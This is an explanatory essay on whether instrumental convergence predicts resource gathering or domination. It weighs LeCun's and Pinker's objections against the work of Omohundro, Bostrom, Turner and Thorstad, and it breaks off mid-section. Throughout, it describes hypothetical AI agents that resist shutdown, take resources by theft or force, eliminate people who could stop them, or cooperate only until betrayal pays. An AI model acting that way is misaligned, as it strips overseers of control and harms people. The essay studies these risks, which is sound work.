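# Whether instrumental convergence predicts gathering resources or dominating others

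## The thesis, the objection from human behaviour, and the reply

The instrumental convergence thesis is the claim that some means help with a wide range of ends, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those means whatever they ultimately want. An agent here is anything that picks actions for the sake of outcomes, such as a person, a company or an AI system. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its best-known forms in 2008 and 2012. Both had future AI systems in mind, and the thesis now supports much of the worry that such systems might take control away from people. But it is a claim about intelligent agents in general, so we can compare it with the ones we already know, such as people. A common objection starts from a remark made by several well-known scientists, that clever people are seldom the ones who want to rule.

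### Ends and means

An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve a final one. Suppose a parent wants her children to grow up healthy and secure, a painter wants to finish a series of large canvases, and a campaigner wants her town to stop emptying sewage into the river. These final goals have almost nothing in common, but savings, a qualification and useful contacts would help all three people, even if none of them valued money or diplomas for their own sake. Savings would support the parent if she lost her job, let the painter work for a year without commissions and pay for the campaigner's lawyer. A teaching certificate would help the parent earn a steady income and the painter cover the rent, and a chemistry degree would make officials listen more patiently to the campaigner.

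Resources are things that are useful for many different goals, such as savings, skills and contacts. For an AI system, they would also include energy and computing capacity. An agent's options are the outcomes it can still bring about. Gaining resources usually gives an agent more options, but a painter who signs away ten years of work for a large advance has more money and fewer options.

Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an explanatory article written for readers new to AI alignment, has a more exact version. Take a very large collection of possible goals and work out, for each, the strategy that would best achieve it. If nearly all of those best strategies fall into one class, such as "gather more resources", that class is instrumentally convergent. In symbols, with $U_k$ for the $k$-th goal, $\pi$ for a strategy and $X$ for the class, the claim is that

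$$\underset{\pi}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \mathbb{E}[U_k \mid \pi] \in X$$

for most $k$. The article suggests 90 per cent as a threshold and admits that the figure is arbitrary.

Under this formulation, an agent needs no special drive towards $X$ to pursue it, just as travellers buy plane tickets because they want to be somewhere else. The claim concerns most goals, so it allows exceptions. Someone who treasures a particular oak will not fell it, however many other projects the timber would serve. It is also not enough for a strategy to beat doing nothing; it must be part of the agent's best plan. In Arbital's example, a $20,000 ticket would get you to San Francisco, but buying it is not part of your best plan if another seller charges $400. The same holds for ruling people. Seizing the town hall might well help the campaigner clean up the river, but a lawsuit would probably help more and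 would not put her in prison.

### The objection

In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, for years Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that people confuse intelligence with the urge to dominate. They thought this confusion was natural because intelligence helped our primate ancestors climb the social hierarchy. But intelligence by itself, they wrote, "does not generate the drive for domination, any more than horns do". They pointed out that female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, that female orangutans do not seek dominance, and that the humans who pursue positions of power are rarely the most intelligent. LeCun has kept making the point about humans. In a later post, reported by The Decoder, he observed that the smartest person in a company does not automatically become the boss.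 He also told the Financial Times, in an interview excerpted in Belshaw's *AI, domination, and moral character*, that the supposed link between intelligence and the desire to dominate is "not even true for humans", and gave Einstein as an example.

The psychologist Steven Pinker reached the same conclusion independently. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, Pinker (2015) accused people who predict AI catastrophe of projecting "alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He granted that history contains despots, but attributed them to natural selection acting on one species of primate. He asked why nobody imagines AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no wish to dominate a civilisation.

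Both men were mainly attacking the idea that a sufficiently clever machine would come to want power for its own sake, which is cruder than the instrumental convergence thesis. Their central point is that goals have a source other than intelligence, which is evolution for humans and designers for machines. A defender of the thesis can accept all of this. Human behaviour is an illustration in these essays, and it would be unfair to treat it as their whole case.

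LeCun did address the thesis itself in an online discussion from the same year, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. The computer scientist Stuart Russell described a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. If a human might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human, the best plan for fetching coffee includes pressing the button. Russell stressed that the robot has no survival instinct or desire for power. Most of LeCun's answer concerned engineering. He said that only very foolish designers would give a powerful machine such a goal without safeguards, and that mistaken objectives can be corrected as they come to light. But he also turned the observation about behaviour into an argument against the thesis. He said that instrumental goals drive behaviour much less strongly than built-in ones,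 since otherwise one could not explain why orangutans, which are clever and solitary, do not try to dominate others. He has not grown more worried since. The headline of Forlini (2026) gave his position as of 1 October 2026: *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*.

Laid out as an argument, and applied to humans, the objection runs:

1. If the instrumental convergence thesis is true, intelligent humans will generally seek power.
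2. Most intelligent humans do not seek power.
3. So the thesis is false, or the pull towards power is too weak to matter.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Anyone who wants to keep the thesis has to give up one of them.

### The reply

The usual reply is that "power" means different things in the two premises. In the thesis, it means the ability to influence which outcomes occur. This ability grows with resources and options, and it need not involve controlling anyone. Power over others is narrower, since it is the ability to determine what other agents do or get, even against their wishes.

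Neither sense of "power" makes both premises true. In the broad sense, the first premise is fair, but the second is plainly false. People save, study, stay on good terms with former colleagues and avoid closing off possibilities, and clever people do at least as much of this as anyone. Einstein, for example, took a doctorate, held a string of university posts and corresponded with many physicists in Europe. If "power" means rule over others, the second premise looks right, but the first does not follow, because the thesis does not imply that ruling people is the best available means to most human goals.

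I think this reply succeeds against the argument as stated. It does not follow that human behaviour supports the thesis, and Pinker's later writing suggests a rejoinder. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, he lists "dominating rivals and amassing resources" together as goals that evolution bundled with human reasoning. In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* (2018), adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now*, he added that the strength of these goals varies from person to person. If he is right, people may accumulate money because evolution gave them a desire for resources, much as it gave them a taste for sugar. Their saving would then be evidence about primates, but very weak evidence about intelligent agents in general.

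Defenders of the thesis cannot dismiss this point, because they concede a version of it. Arbital treats human curiosity as an evolved drive in its own right, even though gathering information is also a convergent strategy. The pattern of people's behaviour would help distinguish the two explanations. Someone who saves money or pursues a qualification only as a means should save more before a large expense, spend when it arrives, and lose interest in the qualification if it stops being useful. Someone who simply wants to accumulate would carry on regardless. The number of people who save is therefore weaker evidence than the reply suggests, and one has to look at when they save and when they stop.

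Both the objectors and those who make the argument have contributed to the confusion over "power". Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, wrote in a note quoted in Talking Points Memo's *An Important Note on Silicon Valley AI Models (LLMs)* that staying in operation, learning about the world and "gaining control over it" are stepping stones towards almost any other goal. The parent and the painter do learn about the world. But control over the world could mean a well-stocked pantry or a dictatorship, and readers who take it to mean a dictatorship will naturally object that most people don't want one.

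### Three predictions

It helps to replace the word "power" with three predictions that can be tested separately. The last concerns dominance, which means having so much power over others that they can no longer restrain the agent.

| Prediction | What it would look like in the example | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering: agents gather resources and keep options open | The parent saves; the painter takes a teaching certificate | Capable agents regularly pass up cheap, all-purpose means to their goals |
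| Power over others: agents seek to determine what others do or get | The painter angles for a gallery directorship so that she can keep rivals off the walls | Agents decline control over others even where it would serve their goals at little cost |
| Dominance: agents seek power that others can no longer check | The campaigner tries to make herself ruler of the town, beyond the reach of courts and voters | Agents accept, or even prefer, arrangements that let others stop them |

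Dominance is an extreme form of power over others, and an agent could hardly achieve it without gathering a great many resources. But gathering resources is only weak evidence that an agent seeks dominance. If, to use invented numbers, one person in a million seeks dominance, all such people save money, and 80 per cent of everyone else does too, then learning that a stranger saves money would raise the probability that she seeks dominance from one in a million to about one in 800,000. The increase is small because most other people save too. The long list of things people gather therefore answers the objection well enough, but it is poor evidence that intelligent agents tend towards domination.

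For the same reason, the absence of would-be tyrants does not refute the prediction that agents gather resources. Even if nobody wanted to rule, people would still have savings, and those would need explaining. The absence does count against the much stronger claim that agents gather resources without limit and by any method that works.

Some cases fall between gathering resources and gaining power over others. A good is rivalrous if one agent can gain it only when another has less of it. If the painter buys the last studio on the river, someone else goes without, whereas her learning French deprives no one of it. Buying the studio doesn't by itself give her power over the disappointed buyer, though it does give them something to fight about. Status, meaning rank in the eyes of others, is rivalrous almost by definition, since one person can move up a ranking only if another moves down. People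 win status by prestige, which is freely given respect, or by intimidation. A painter whom younger painters admire has high status but may have no power over any of them. Data on how much people want status therefore don't measure how much they want control.

### What the argument about AI needs

If the thesis supported only the gathering prediction, it would be true and not very alarming. An AI system that acquires computing capacity the way a careful household builds savings may be a nuisance or an expense. The argument for catastrophe goes much further. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) sets out a leading version from Joe Carlsmith. In this version, it becomes feasible by 2070 to build powerful AI agents, and there are strong incentives to do so. Building agents with the right goals is much harder than building ones that merely look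 attractive to deploy. Some of the faulty agents seek power over humans in high-impact ways, and this grows until humanity as a whole has lost its power, which is an existential catastrophe. Seeking power over humans already goes beyond gathering, and the loss of all human power is dominance in the sense of the table. Thorstad, who grades the claims more finely than the table does, concludes that the leading arguments for the thesis do not support a version strong enough for Carlsmith's argument.

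Russell's coffee robot has no desire for power over others but can still have a reason to take it, and a little arithmetic shows when. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 to the robot and the human switches it off first with probability $p$. The robot can expect $1-p$ if it leaves the button alone and 1 if it presses, so, as Russell said, pressing is better for any $p$ above zero. Now suppose pressing also reduces the robot's expected payoff by $c$. The robot then presses only when $c$ is smaller than $p$. Zador replied in the debate that attacking humans invites retaliation, which makes $c$ large. LeCun wanted safeguards in the objective itself, which also make $c$ large. Russell worried that designers will leave something out of the objective, so that $c$ is small or zero in the very cases where it needed to be large. None of the three disputed that a coffee robot has a reason to stay switched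 on.

Ordinary people face a large $c$ because others would stop them if they tried to seize control, and because most of them would hate to do it anyway. Thorstad says that hardly anyone seeks world domination, partly because it would fail, but also because most normal people find the prospect unappealing. How much human behaviour should reassure us about AI depends on which reason matters more. If people hold back mainly because they care about one another, an AI system that shared that concern would also hold back, however capable it became. But human restraint is a poor guide to how an agent strong enough to seize control would behave if people hold back mainly because no individual has that strength.

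## What Omohundro and Bostrom actually predicted

The two restraints on people, concern for others and the likelihood of being stopped, already appear in the papers that shaped the thesis. Omohundro and Bostrom made their most alarming predictions about agents that lack one or both restraints, a condition that summaries can easily omit. In *Autonomous Systems Paper and Media Interest*, Omohundro (2014) linked to his publisher's press release about one of these papers, and the link contained the words "chess robots to cause judgment day".

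### Omohundro's drives

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, used "drive" for a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it. He expected sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design to have drives to improve themselves, protect their goals from alteration, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. The published version, Omohundro (2008), opens with his warning that a chess-playing robot designed without special precautions will resist being turned off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and try to acquire resources without regard for anyone else's safety.

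In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, Omohundro (2009) begins his argument for the resource drive with a system that takes whatever actions are most likely to accomplish its goal. A utility function gives each outcome a number for how desirable the system finds it, and expected utility is the probability-weighted average of those numbers. Omohundro then cites a theorem from economics that an agent leaves itself open to exploitation unless it acts as if it were maximising expected utility. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles for ever, burning fuel without ending up better off. A system that can rewrite itself would look for such weaknesses and, if the repair took few enough resources, remove them before anyone took advantage.

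Resources enter at this point. Let $\Pi(R)$ be the set of plans that an agent can carry out with resources $R$. The best it can expect is

$$V(R)=\max_{\pi\in\Pi(R)}\mathbb{E}[U\mid\pi]$$

Extra resources add plans to the set without removing any, because the agent can leave the surplus unused. So $V(R')$ is at least as large as $V(R)$ whenever $R'$ includes everything in $R$ and more. This holds whether $U$ counts chess wins or cured patients. The painter who took a large advance lost options only because the money came with ten years of obligations. The inequality doesn't determine how much the extra resources help or what the agent must give up to get them.

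The danger comes from a further premise, that the system has no built-in concern about whom it hurts while pursuing its goal. If its utility function counts only chess wins, injuring a bystander doesn't change its utility unless the injury affects the chess.

The appeal to exploitation is the weaker part of this argument. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) considered an agent whose beliefs break the rules of probability, so that a bookmaker could sell it a set of bets that is bound to lose. An agent that expects to meet no such bookmaker, or that never bets, has little to fear, and correcting its beliefs takes effort. Bostrom concluded that the threat gives no strong general reason to remove every inconsistency. The resource drive doesn't depend on perfect consistency, though, because an agent that plans ahead and prefers more chess wins to fewer already has some reason to want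 a faster computer.

### From trade to murder

In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro argued that the chess robot would have a reason to break into computers for the power to run its algorithms, and to rob banks for money to buy chess books and tutors. It would also have a reason to hurry, since it could use early gains for longer and stop others from using them. If other agents already hold the resources, Omohundro wrote, systems will be motivated to take them by "trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder".

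Domination is on this list as one way of getting what somebody else has. Omohundro did not treat it as valuable in itself or claim that systems would usually choose it. He also did not say how they would choose, but they can do so by comparing expected utility. Suppose, using invented numbers, that extra computing time would bring the robot 20 more wins. It could rent the time with money that would otherwise pay for tutoring worth 8 wins, for a net gain of 12. It could instead break into someone's server, which costs no money but carries a 10 per cent risk of a shutdown that would lose it 50 wins. That is an expected loss of 5 wins, so breaking in has an expected net gain of 15, and the robot would choose it over renting.

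If better policing raises the risk of a shutdown to 30 per cent, the expected loss becomes 15 wins. Breaking in then nets only 5, so the robot pays the rent. The designers could get the same result without any police by making the robot dislike theft as much as it likes 10 wins. At the original risk, breaking in would then be worth 15 minus 10, or 5, which is again less than 12.

As a remedy, Omohundro wanted designers to give autonomous systems cooperative goals, and he wanted machines to be subject to laws and enforcement like those people have made for one another. *Positive Intelligent Technologies*, a page from his company, Self-Aware Systems, argues that money, markets, laws and governments allowed people to cooperate on the scale of cities and countries, and that the next challenge is to extend that cooperation to autonomous technology.

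Enforcement works only while somebody is able to shut the robot down. Once the robot is too strong for that, its dislike of theft is the only restraint left, and that dislike has to cover the right things. In the 2008 lecture, Omohundro imagined a system whose designers had made it feel revulsion at changing its own code. The system might get around the revulsion by building other agents to run the improved code for it. By the same reasoning, a robot that hated stealing could hire someone to steal for it. "Unless explicitly counteracted" therefore does limit the prediction, but counteracting a drive may take much more than adding a rule.

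Omohundro compared the chess robot to "a paranoid human sociopath fixated on chess", not to an ordinary person. By the estimates he gave in 2013, sociopaths make up 4 per cent of the population, 20 per cent of prisoners and more than half of those convicted of serious crimes, and laws usually keep them from causing harm. His prediction is about agents without sympathy, so Einstein's lack of interest in ruling anyone is no evidence against it, and a careful household's savings are at most weak evidence for it.

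The comparison with sociopaths also has a drawback, because it invites Pinker's reply that people are projecting a human vice onto machines. *Humans evolved to be selfish, aggressive, and greedy*, a page on the companion site to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the argument without assuming that vice. Matter and energy are useful for almost every goal, so a system can secure them without greed or aggression, and on this view the danger comes from its securing them. That answers Pinker's point about psychology, but it doesn't tell us whether securing resources will usually mean taking things from people, which depends on prices and risks like those in the robot's calculation.

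Omohundro's tone varied. In the abstract of *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), he wrote that the resource drive leads to "rapid physical expansion and imperialism", though he called the drives "unbridled" in the sentence introducing them. In the abstract for a talk, *Creating a Cooperative Future* (2009), he asked whether emerging technologies would lead to more cooperation or more conflict, and treated the outcome as something good design could influence. He also expected an agent that could not overpower another to seek peace, because fighting wastes the resources of both.

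### Bostrom's two claims

In his definition of instrumental convergence, Bostrom claims that attaining certain instrumental values would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal, for a wide range of final goals and situations. He infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those values. He names five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources.

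One can accept that a resource would help an agent and still deny that the agent will pursue it. Let $\Delta$ be how much the resource would raise the agent's chance of success, and $c$ how much the effort of getting it would lower that chance. The resource helps if $\Delta>0$, but the agent has reason to pursue it only if $\Delta>c$. Even then, another plan may be better, as with the overpriced plane ticket.

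Bostrom himself gives several examples of this gap. An agent with access to reliable expert advice may not need much knowledge of its own. The sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, fixes itself there permanently, and then digests part of its brain, which it no longer needs. Handloom weavers may have had good instrumental reasons to oppose mechanised looms, which made textile production more efficient but made the weavers' skills worthless.

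Bostrom also says that more intelligent agents are more likely to recognise their instrumental reasons. This makes the step from "would help" to "will pursue" safer in one respect, because a clever agent will seldom overlook a useful resource. But a clever agent is also better at noticing when a resource isn't worth acquiring. Intelligence makes $\Delta$ and $c$ easier to see, but it doesn't make $\Delta$ larger than $c$. Bostrom also doesn't say how many goals make a "wide range", a question that later mathematical work took up for simple settings.

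In a footnote, Bostrom explains why he avoided Omohundro's word "drive". It suggests a psychological tug that willpower may sometimes resist, and nobody would normally say that people have a drive to fill out their tax returns. Filing taxes is still a fairly convergent instrumental goal in modern societies, because it averts trouble that would get in the way of many other goals. This bears on LeCun's argument that instrumental goals move behaviour much less than built-in ones, since a great many people file a tax return every year although very few long to do it. LeCun could fairly answer that they file because of the penalties, but that is a point about $c$ and $\Delta$ in a particular society and gives no reason to think that instrumental goals are weak in general.

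### Why Bostrom expected no modest stopping point

Bostrom begins his discussion of resources with people, who usually seek far more than their basic biological needs require. They do this partly for comfort and convenience, but a great deal of it, he says, has social motives. People accumulate wealth and spend it conspicuously to gain status, mates, friends and influence. Perhaps less commonly, they want money for altruistic purposes or for expensive projects unrelated to their social standing.

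This passage complicates the use of human saving as a simple illustration of the thesis. If people accumulate largely to compete with other people, we can learn little from their behaviour about an agent that has nobody to compete with. But Bostrom called it "entirely unwarranted" to suppose that a superintelligence outside any competitive social world would stop at some modest level, with enough computers to run its mind and a virtual reality to enjoy. His reasons do not depend on human nature.

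Bostrom argues that the value of resources depends on their uses, which depend on the available technology. With mature technology, an agent could turn matter and energy towards almost any goal. It could run its own mind faster and for longer, create new lives or whole simulated civilisations, or build backup systems and defences. Such projects could easily use more than one planet's worth of material, so the agent would not run out of good uses for extra resources as quickly as a household would.

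Getting more resources would also become easier. Bostrom imagines von Neumann probes, spacecraft that repair and copy themselves. A single successful launch could let an agent gradually colonise a large part of the observable universe. In the notation above, $c$ comes close to zero, so almost any positive $\Delta$ is enough. This removes much of the difference between resources that would help an agent and resources it will pursue. Even an agent that cared only about what happens on its home planet could find distant matter worth collecting, since it could build computers to work out better uses for the planet and ever stronger defences around it.

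Impatience would not necessarily end the process. Suppose that a probe launched in year $t$ brings resources worth $v$ at a cost of $k$, both valued as of that year, and that the agent discounts the future by a factor $\delta$ each year. From today's standpoint the launch is worth

$$\delta^t(v-k)$$

The factor $\delta^t$ shrinks towards zero but never changes the sign. A launch worth making today would also be worth making in a hundred million years, if $v$ and $k$ stayed the same. Bostrom makes this point in a footnote, adding that the delay before a probe produces any benefit changes the comparison only by a constant factor.

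Another footnote describes an agent whose goal sounds limited, to make 32 paperclips. After making them, an agent that maximises expected utility could still use extra resources to check that there were 32, that each met the specification, and that the check itself contained no mistakes. Suppose it starts out 99 per cent sure and each round of tests removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt. The rounds add 0.9 percentage points of confidence, then 0.09, then 0.009, and so on. The gains shrink quickly but never reach zero. If testing has no drawbacks and nothing else would serve the goal better, the agent keeps testing and collecting resources for more tests.

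The footnote depends heavily on the words "no relevant cost". If each round had a drawback equivalent to a one-in-a-million drop in the chance of success, the agent would run four rounds and stop, because the fifth would add only nine parts in ten million. The footnote also depends on the agent being a maximiser, since an agent content with 99 per cent would never run the first test. The example shows that an agent with a small goal may still seek vast resources, but not that every such agent would expand into space.

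### An agent without rivals

The strongest claim in Bostrom's section is that an extremely wide range of final goals would lead a superintelligent singleton to acquire resources without limit. He defines this singleton as a superintelligent agent that faces no significant intelligent rivals or opposition and can therefore determine global policy unilaterally. Its infrastructure would spread outwards in a rough sphere until the accelerating expansion of the universe put the remaining matter out of reach.

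An agent that can determine global policy unilaterally already has dominance. In this part of the paper, Bostrom therefore assumes dominance and derives unlimited resource gathering from it. He also assumes that the space the agent can expand into with little effort is uninhabited. Quoting the passage as proof that intelligent agents seek dominance reverses his argument.

In his discussion of cognitive enhancement, Bostrom describes how an agent might become dominant. An agent with fairly unbounded goals, in a position to become the first superintelligence, might gain a decisive advantage and shape the future to its own preferences. Such an agent would place a very high value on making itself more intelligent. In this case, pursuing greater intelligence, an ordinary instrumental goal, can end in dominance. Bostrom calls this a special case, and it requires both fairly unbounded goals and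 the opportunity to become the first superintelligence.

His claims are much weaker outside such cases. Agents without technology that makes expansion easy may often find it not worthwhile, and the same may be true of agents that compete with others of similar power. A latecomer may find that its competitors have already taken everything within reach. He says that when a superintelligence can't rule out powerful rivals, strategic considerations complicate its reasons in ways that nobody yet fully understands. It might suspect that it is in a simulation run by another superintelligence, and choose its behaviour accordingly.

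A singleton would also have reasons not to develop some technologies. It might have no use for them, find that they take too many resources, or have a final goal that forbids them. A world government might avoid inventing things that would make rebellion easier. And because it would have no rivals, a singleton would lack one of the most common motives for developing weapons.

Rivals can therefore either discourage or encourage an agent from gathering resources. They make expansion harder and more dangerous, but they also give the agent reasons to accumulate that it would not have alone, such as defence and, among people, status. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, pointed out that such an agent would have to compare what it can expect from cooperating with what it can expect from an attack that might fail.

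### How far the texts support the reply

Neither Bostrom's five instrumental values nor the four groups of drives in Omohundro's 2013 account (self-protection, resource acquisition, efficiency and self-improvement) include ruling others. On this point, the reply to the objection from human behaviour is right about the texts. The clever people LeCun and Pinker cite, who don't want to rule, are not counterexamples to anything in them.

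The reply's list of saving, learning and making allies fits less closely. Saving and learning correspond to values that Bostrom names. Making allies doesn't, although both men describe similar ways of dealing with other agents. Bostrom suggests that an agent might make honouring its past commitments a new final goal and let others verify the change, so that they could trust it in a bargain. Omohundro, crediting Carl Shulman, describes an agent that gives itself a desire for retribution so that its threats will deter attackers. Both devices make sense for an agent that has to deal with others, but would be much less useful to one that could ignore them.

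The passage hardest to reconcile with the reply is at the end of Bostrom's paper. He writes that an agent that only wants to calculate the decimals of pi would have reason "in many situations" to acquire unlimited physical resources and, if possible, to eliminate potential threats to itself and its goals. People who might switch it off or change its goals are potential threats. Eliminating everyone who could check the agent comes very close to dominance as an instrumental goal, and "many situations" is much broader than the case of a singleton. Because he includes hedges such as "if possible", Bostrom isn't making a prediction about every intelligent agent, but he is still predicting more than the harmless accumulation of resources.

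Bostrom writes that it might be possible to arrange things so that the pi calculator does best by promoting human welfare. But if its circumstances changed, and it came to expect more decimals from destroying humanity than from cooperating, its behaviour would "instantly take a sinister turn". An agent of this kind could therefore keep its word for years without caring about anyone, and its record would look the same as that of an agent that did care. He concludes that designers should not rely on instrumental reasons to keep a future superintelligence safe.

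An agent can also do great harm without ruling anyone. If it covers a valley with solar panels and computers, the farmers lose their land without the agent needing to give them orders or want their obedience. The reply contrasts gathering with a wish to rule, but this kind of displacement is gathering that does harm without any attempt to govern. Omohundro's first-mover advantage works in much the same way, since an agent that takes a resource early keeps others from using it, even if it never meets them.

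Omohundro and Bostrom thus both tie serious harm to agents whose goals give other people too little weight and who find taking from others easier or safer than trading with them. Most people are not like that, so Omohundro and Bostrom would have expected them not to seize power, but so would almost anyone who rejected the thesis. Stronger evidence against the two papers would be a capable agent that was indifferent to other people and had nothing to fear from them, yet repeatedly left useful and easily taken resources alone.

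## What the formal models prove about options and resources

Bostrom did not say how many goals make a "wide range", and Omohundro showed that extra resources cannot hurt, but not how much they help. Several researchers have since built small mathematical models that let one count the goals that favour an action and calculate how much it helps. A simpler example, made up for this report, shows what such counting can and can't do.

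### What an extra option is worth

Suppose we know nothing about an agent's goals, so we draw the utility of each outcome at random, independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The agent faces two doors. The first leads to a single outcome, and the second lets it choose between two others. Each of the three outcomes is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, so it opens the second door with probability 2/3. If the second door led to nine outcomes, the probability would be 9/10, which is the threshold Arbital suggested for calling a strategy convergent.

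A price weakens this tendency quickly. If opening the door with two outcomes costs the agent $c$ in utility, the probability that it does so falls to

$$\frac{2}{3}-c+\frac{c^3}{3}$$

This reaches one half when $c$ is about 0.17. At any higher price, most agents would rather have the single outcome.

Each additional option also adds less than the one before. The best of $n$ randomly drawn outcomes has an expected utility of $n/(n+1)$, which is 0.50 for one option, 0.91 for ten and 0.99 for a hundred. Going from one option to ten raises the agent's expected utility by 0.41, but going from ten to a hundred raises it by only 0.08.

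Suppose instead that the agent is hard to please, so that only one outcome in 1,000 satisfies it and all the others are worthless. The chance that at least one of $n$ options is satisfactory is then $1-0.999^n$, or about 1 per cent with ten options, 10 per cent with a hundred and 63 per cent with a thousand. Someone choosing a place for lunch is roughly in the position of the first agent, while a patient who needs a matching bone marrow donor is closer to the second. Both are better off with more options, but the patient has reason to keep searching for much longer.

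### Turner and colleagues' theorem

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a general result of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They wanted to settle whether people who expect intelligent agents to seek power are projecting human traits onto machines, as LeCun, Zador and Pinker had suggested.

Their setting is a Markov decision process, a standard model in machine learning. It has a finite number of states, and the agent's actions move it from one state to another. A reward function gives each state a number, which is the reward the agent collects there. A discount rate $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 determines how much later rewards count. A policy specifies what to do in every state, and an optimal policy achieves the largest possible discounted total reward. Turner and colleagues used optimal policies to model highly intelligent agents.

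They define the power of a state as the average, over many possible reward functions, of how well an agent starting there could do:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the total reward that the best policy collects from state $s$ under reward function $R$. The formula subtracts the reward for $s$ because the agent can't change which state it starts in. The fraction in front stops the figure from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

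With rewards drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, a shutdown state that the agent can never leave has power 1/2, the expected reward of a single state. A state in a two-state room where the agent can stay in either state indefinitely has power 2/3, the expected reward of the better of the two. If the agent has to leave one of those states each time it enters, the power of the other falls to about 0.58 for a very patient agent.

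This is power in the broad sense. The definition includes no other agents, so a castaway with a good boat would have more power than one without.

The figures depend on which reward functions go into the average. If the agent is certain to want shutdown, the shutdown state has the greatest power. Turner and colleagues therefore defined "most goals" without favouring one distribution, by taking any set of rewards and considering every way of reshuffling it among the states. As Thorstad restates their main results, if the possibilities open from one state include a relabelled copy of those open from another, the first state has greater power under at least as many reshufflings as the second does. Similarly, when two actions lead into separate regions that the agent can't reach in any other way, and the larger region contains a copy of the smaller, entering the larger region is optimal under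 at least as many reshufflings as entering the smaller one.

If a goal favours the smaller region, swapping its rewards with those of the copy inside the larger region produces a goal that favours the larger region. Every goal that favours the smaller region therefore has a counterpart that favours the larger one, and the larger region's extra states can only increase the number of goals that favour it. Because shutdown is usually a single state with no way out, most reshufflings of a goal's rewards favour almost any alternative that keeps the agent running.

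"Most" here means only that there are at least as many goals on one side as on the other, which is a much weaker claim than Arbital's 90 per cent. The theorem also concerns irreversible steps more than reversible ones. Turner and colleagues proved that if an agent can move back and forth between two states in one step, the difference in power between them is at most $1-\gamma$ times the range of possible rewards. For rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, that is at most 0.01. A patient agent therefore loses almost nothing by taking a step it can immediately reverse, but it may lose a great deal by taking one it can't undo.

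The results so far do not show that agents will gather resources or harm others. Turner and colleagues thought their results suggested this, and conjectured that the best policy for a patient agent will usually involve gathering resources at the expense of other agents. They did not prove this, and a proof would need at least a model of resources and of the agents who lose them.

### Objections to counting goals

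Thorstad objects to the gap between the theorem and the conjecture. The theorem supports the premise that an agent that already had a goal disastrous for humanity would have reason to resist being switched off. But the argument for catastrophe also needs the premise that agents have such goals, and Thorstad accuses Turner and colleagues of shifting from the first premise to the second.

Thorstad argues that taking as many resources as possible may not keep an agent's options open, because disempowering people could also close options, since it might leave the agent with fewer others to deal with. An agent may also value open options without valuing them enough to cause a catastrophe. The agent seeks power by definition, but this doesn't show that it will take resources or disempower people, because power here means being well placed to achieve one's goals, whatever they are. An agent that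 wants to save the whales or drink green tea also seeks power in this sense.

In his next objection, he replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states called Dreamland, where the agent can move freely but can never leave. Every state in Dreamland is harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so by the same theorem most reshufflings of the rewards favour going in. With 98 states in Dreamland and two in the only other room, a very patient agent with uniformly drawn rewards would go to Dreamland 98 per cent of the time.

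Defenders of the theorem can accept this result, but then the danger is easy to remedy. Or they can say that a clever agent would notice that the sheep-counting states are much alike and value them alike. Thorstad is sympathetic to that answer, but it means that the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent will do, and the case for expecting it to avoid shutdown rested on that number. This seems right, because one can divide a future into many states or describe it as a single one, and an agent's behaviour shouldn't depend on which description a modeller prefers. To use the theorem in practice, one first has to know which differences between states the agent cares about.

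Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about actual agents by permuting their goals. Suppose an agent values shutdown at 3, the states in one room at 2 and the states in a second room at 1. It will shut itself down. If we swap the 3 with one of the 1s, it will enter the second room instead, but the agent doesn't have those values, and the swap matters only if it could easily have ended up with them. Thorstad compares this with his own choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. Adding blackmail and murder to the options creates many more orderings in which a crime ranks first (18 of the 24 possible), but it doesn't make it any likelier that his upbringing would have given him one of them.

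How reassuring this is depends on how training shapes AI systems. Permutations are irrelevant if training reliably produces values close to the intended ones, but counting becomes relevant again for any values that training leaves more or less to chance. Turner and colleagues expected later work to extend the theory from optimal policies to learned ones. Turner later came to think that instrumental convergence depends on the AI system's psychology. A theorem about optimal policies doesn't cover this, because an optimal policy has no psychology beyond a reward function and a perfect ability to maximise it.

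### Resources spread over regions

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) had already presented a model that included resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares worked with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. They considered an agent with a particular utility function, rather than averaging over goals, and asked when it would strip resources from a part of the world it doesn't care about.

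The model's universe consists of separate regions. At each step the agent divides its resources among the regions and acts in each one. The resources it puts in a region determine which actions it can take there, and an action may use up resources or produce more. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it places on the regions' final states. It is indifferent to a region if it values all of that region's final states equally.

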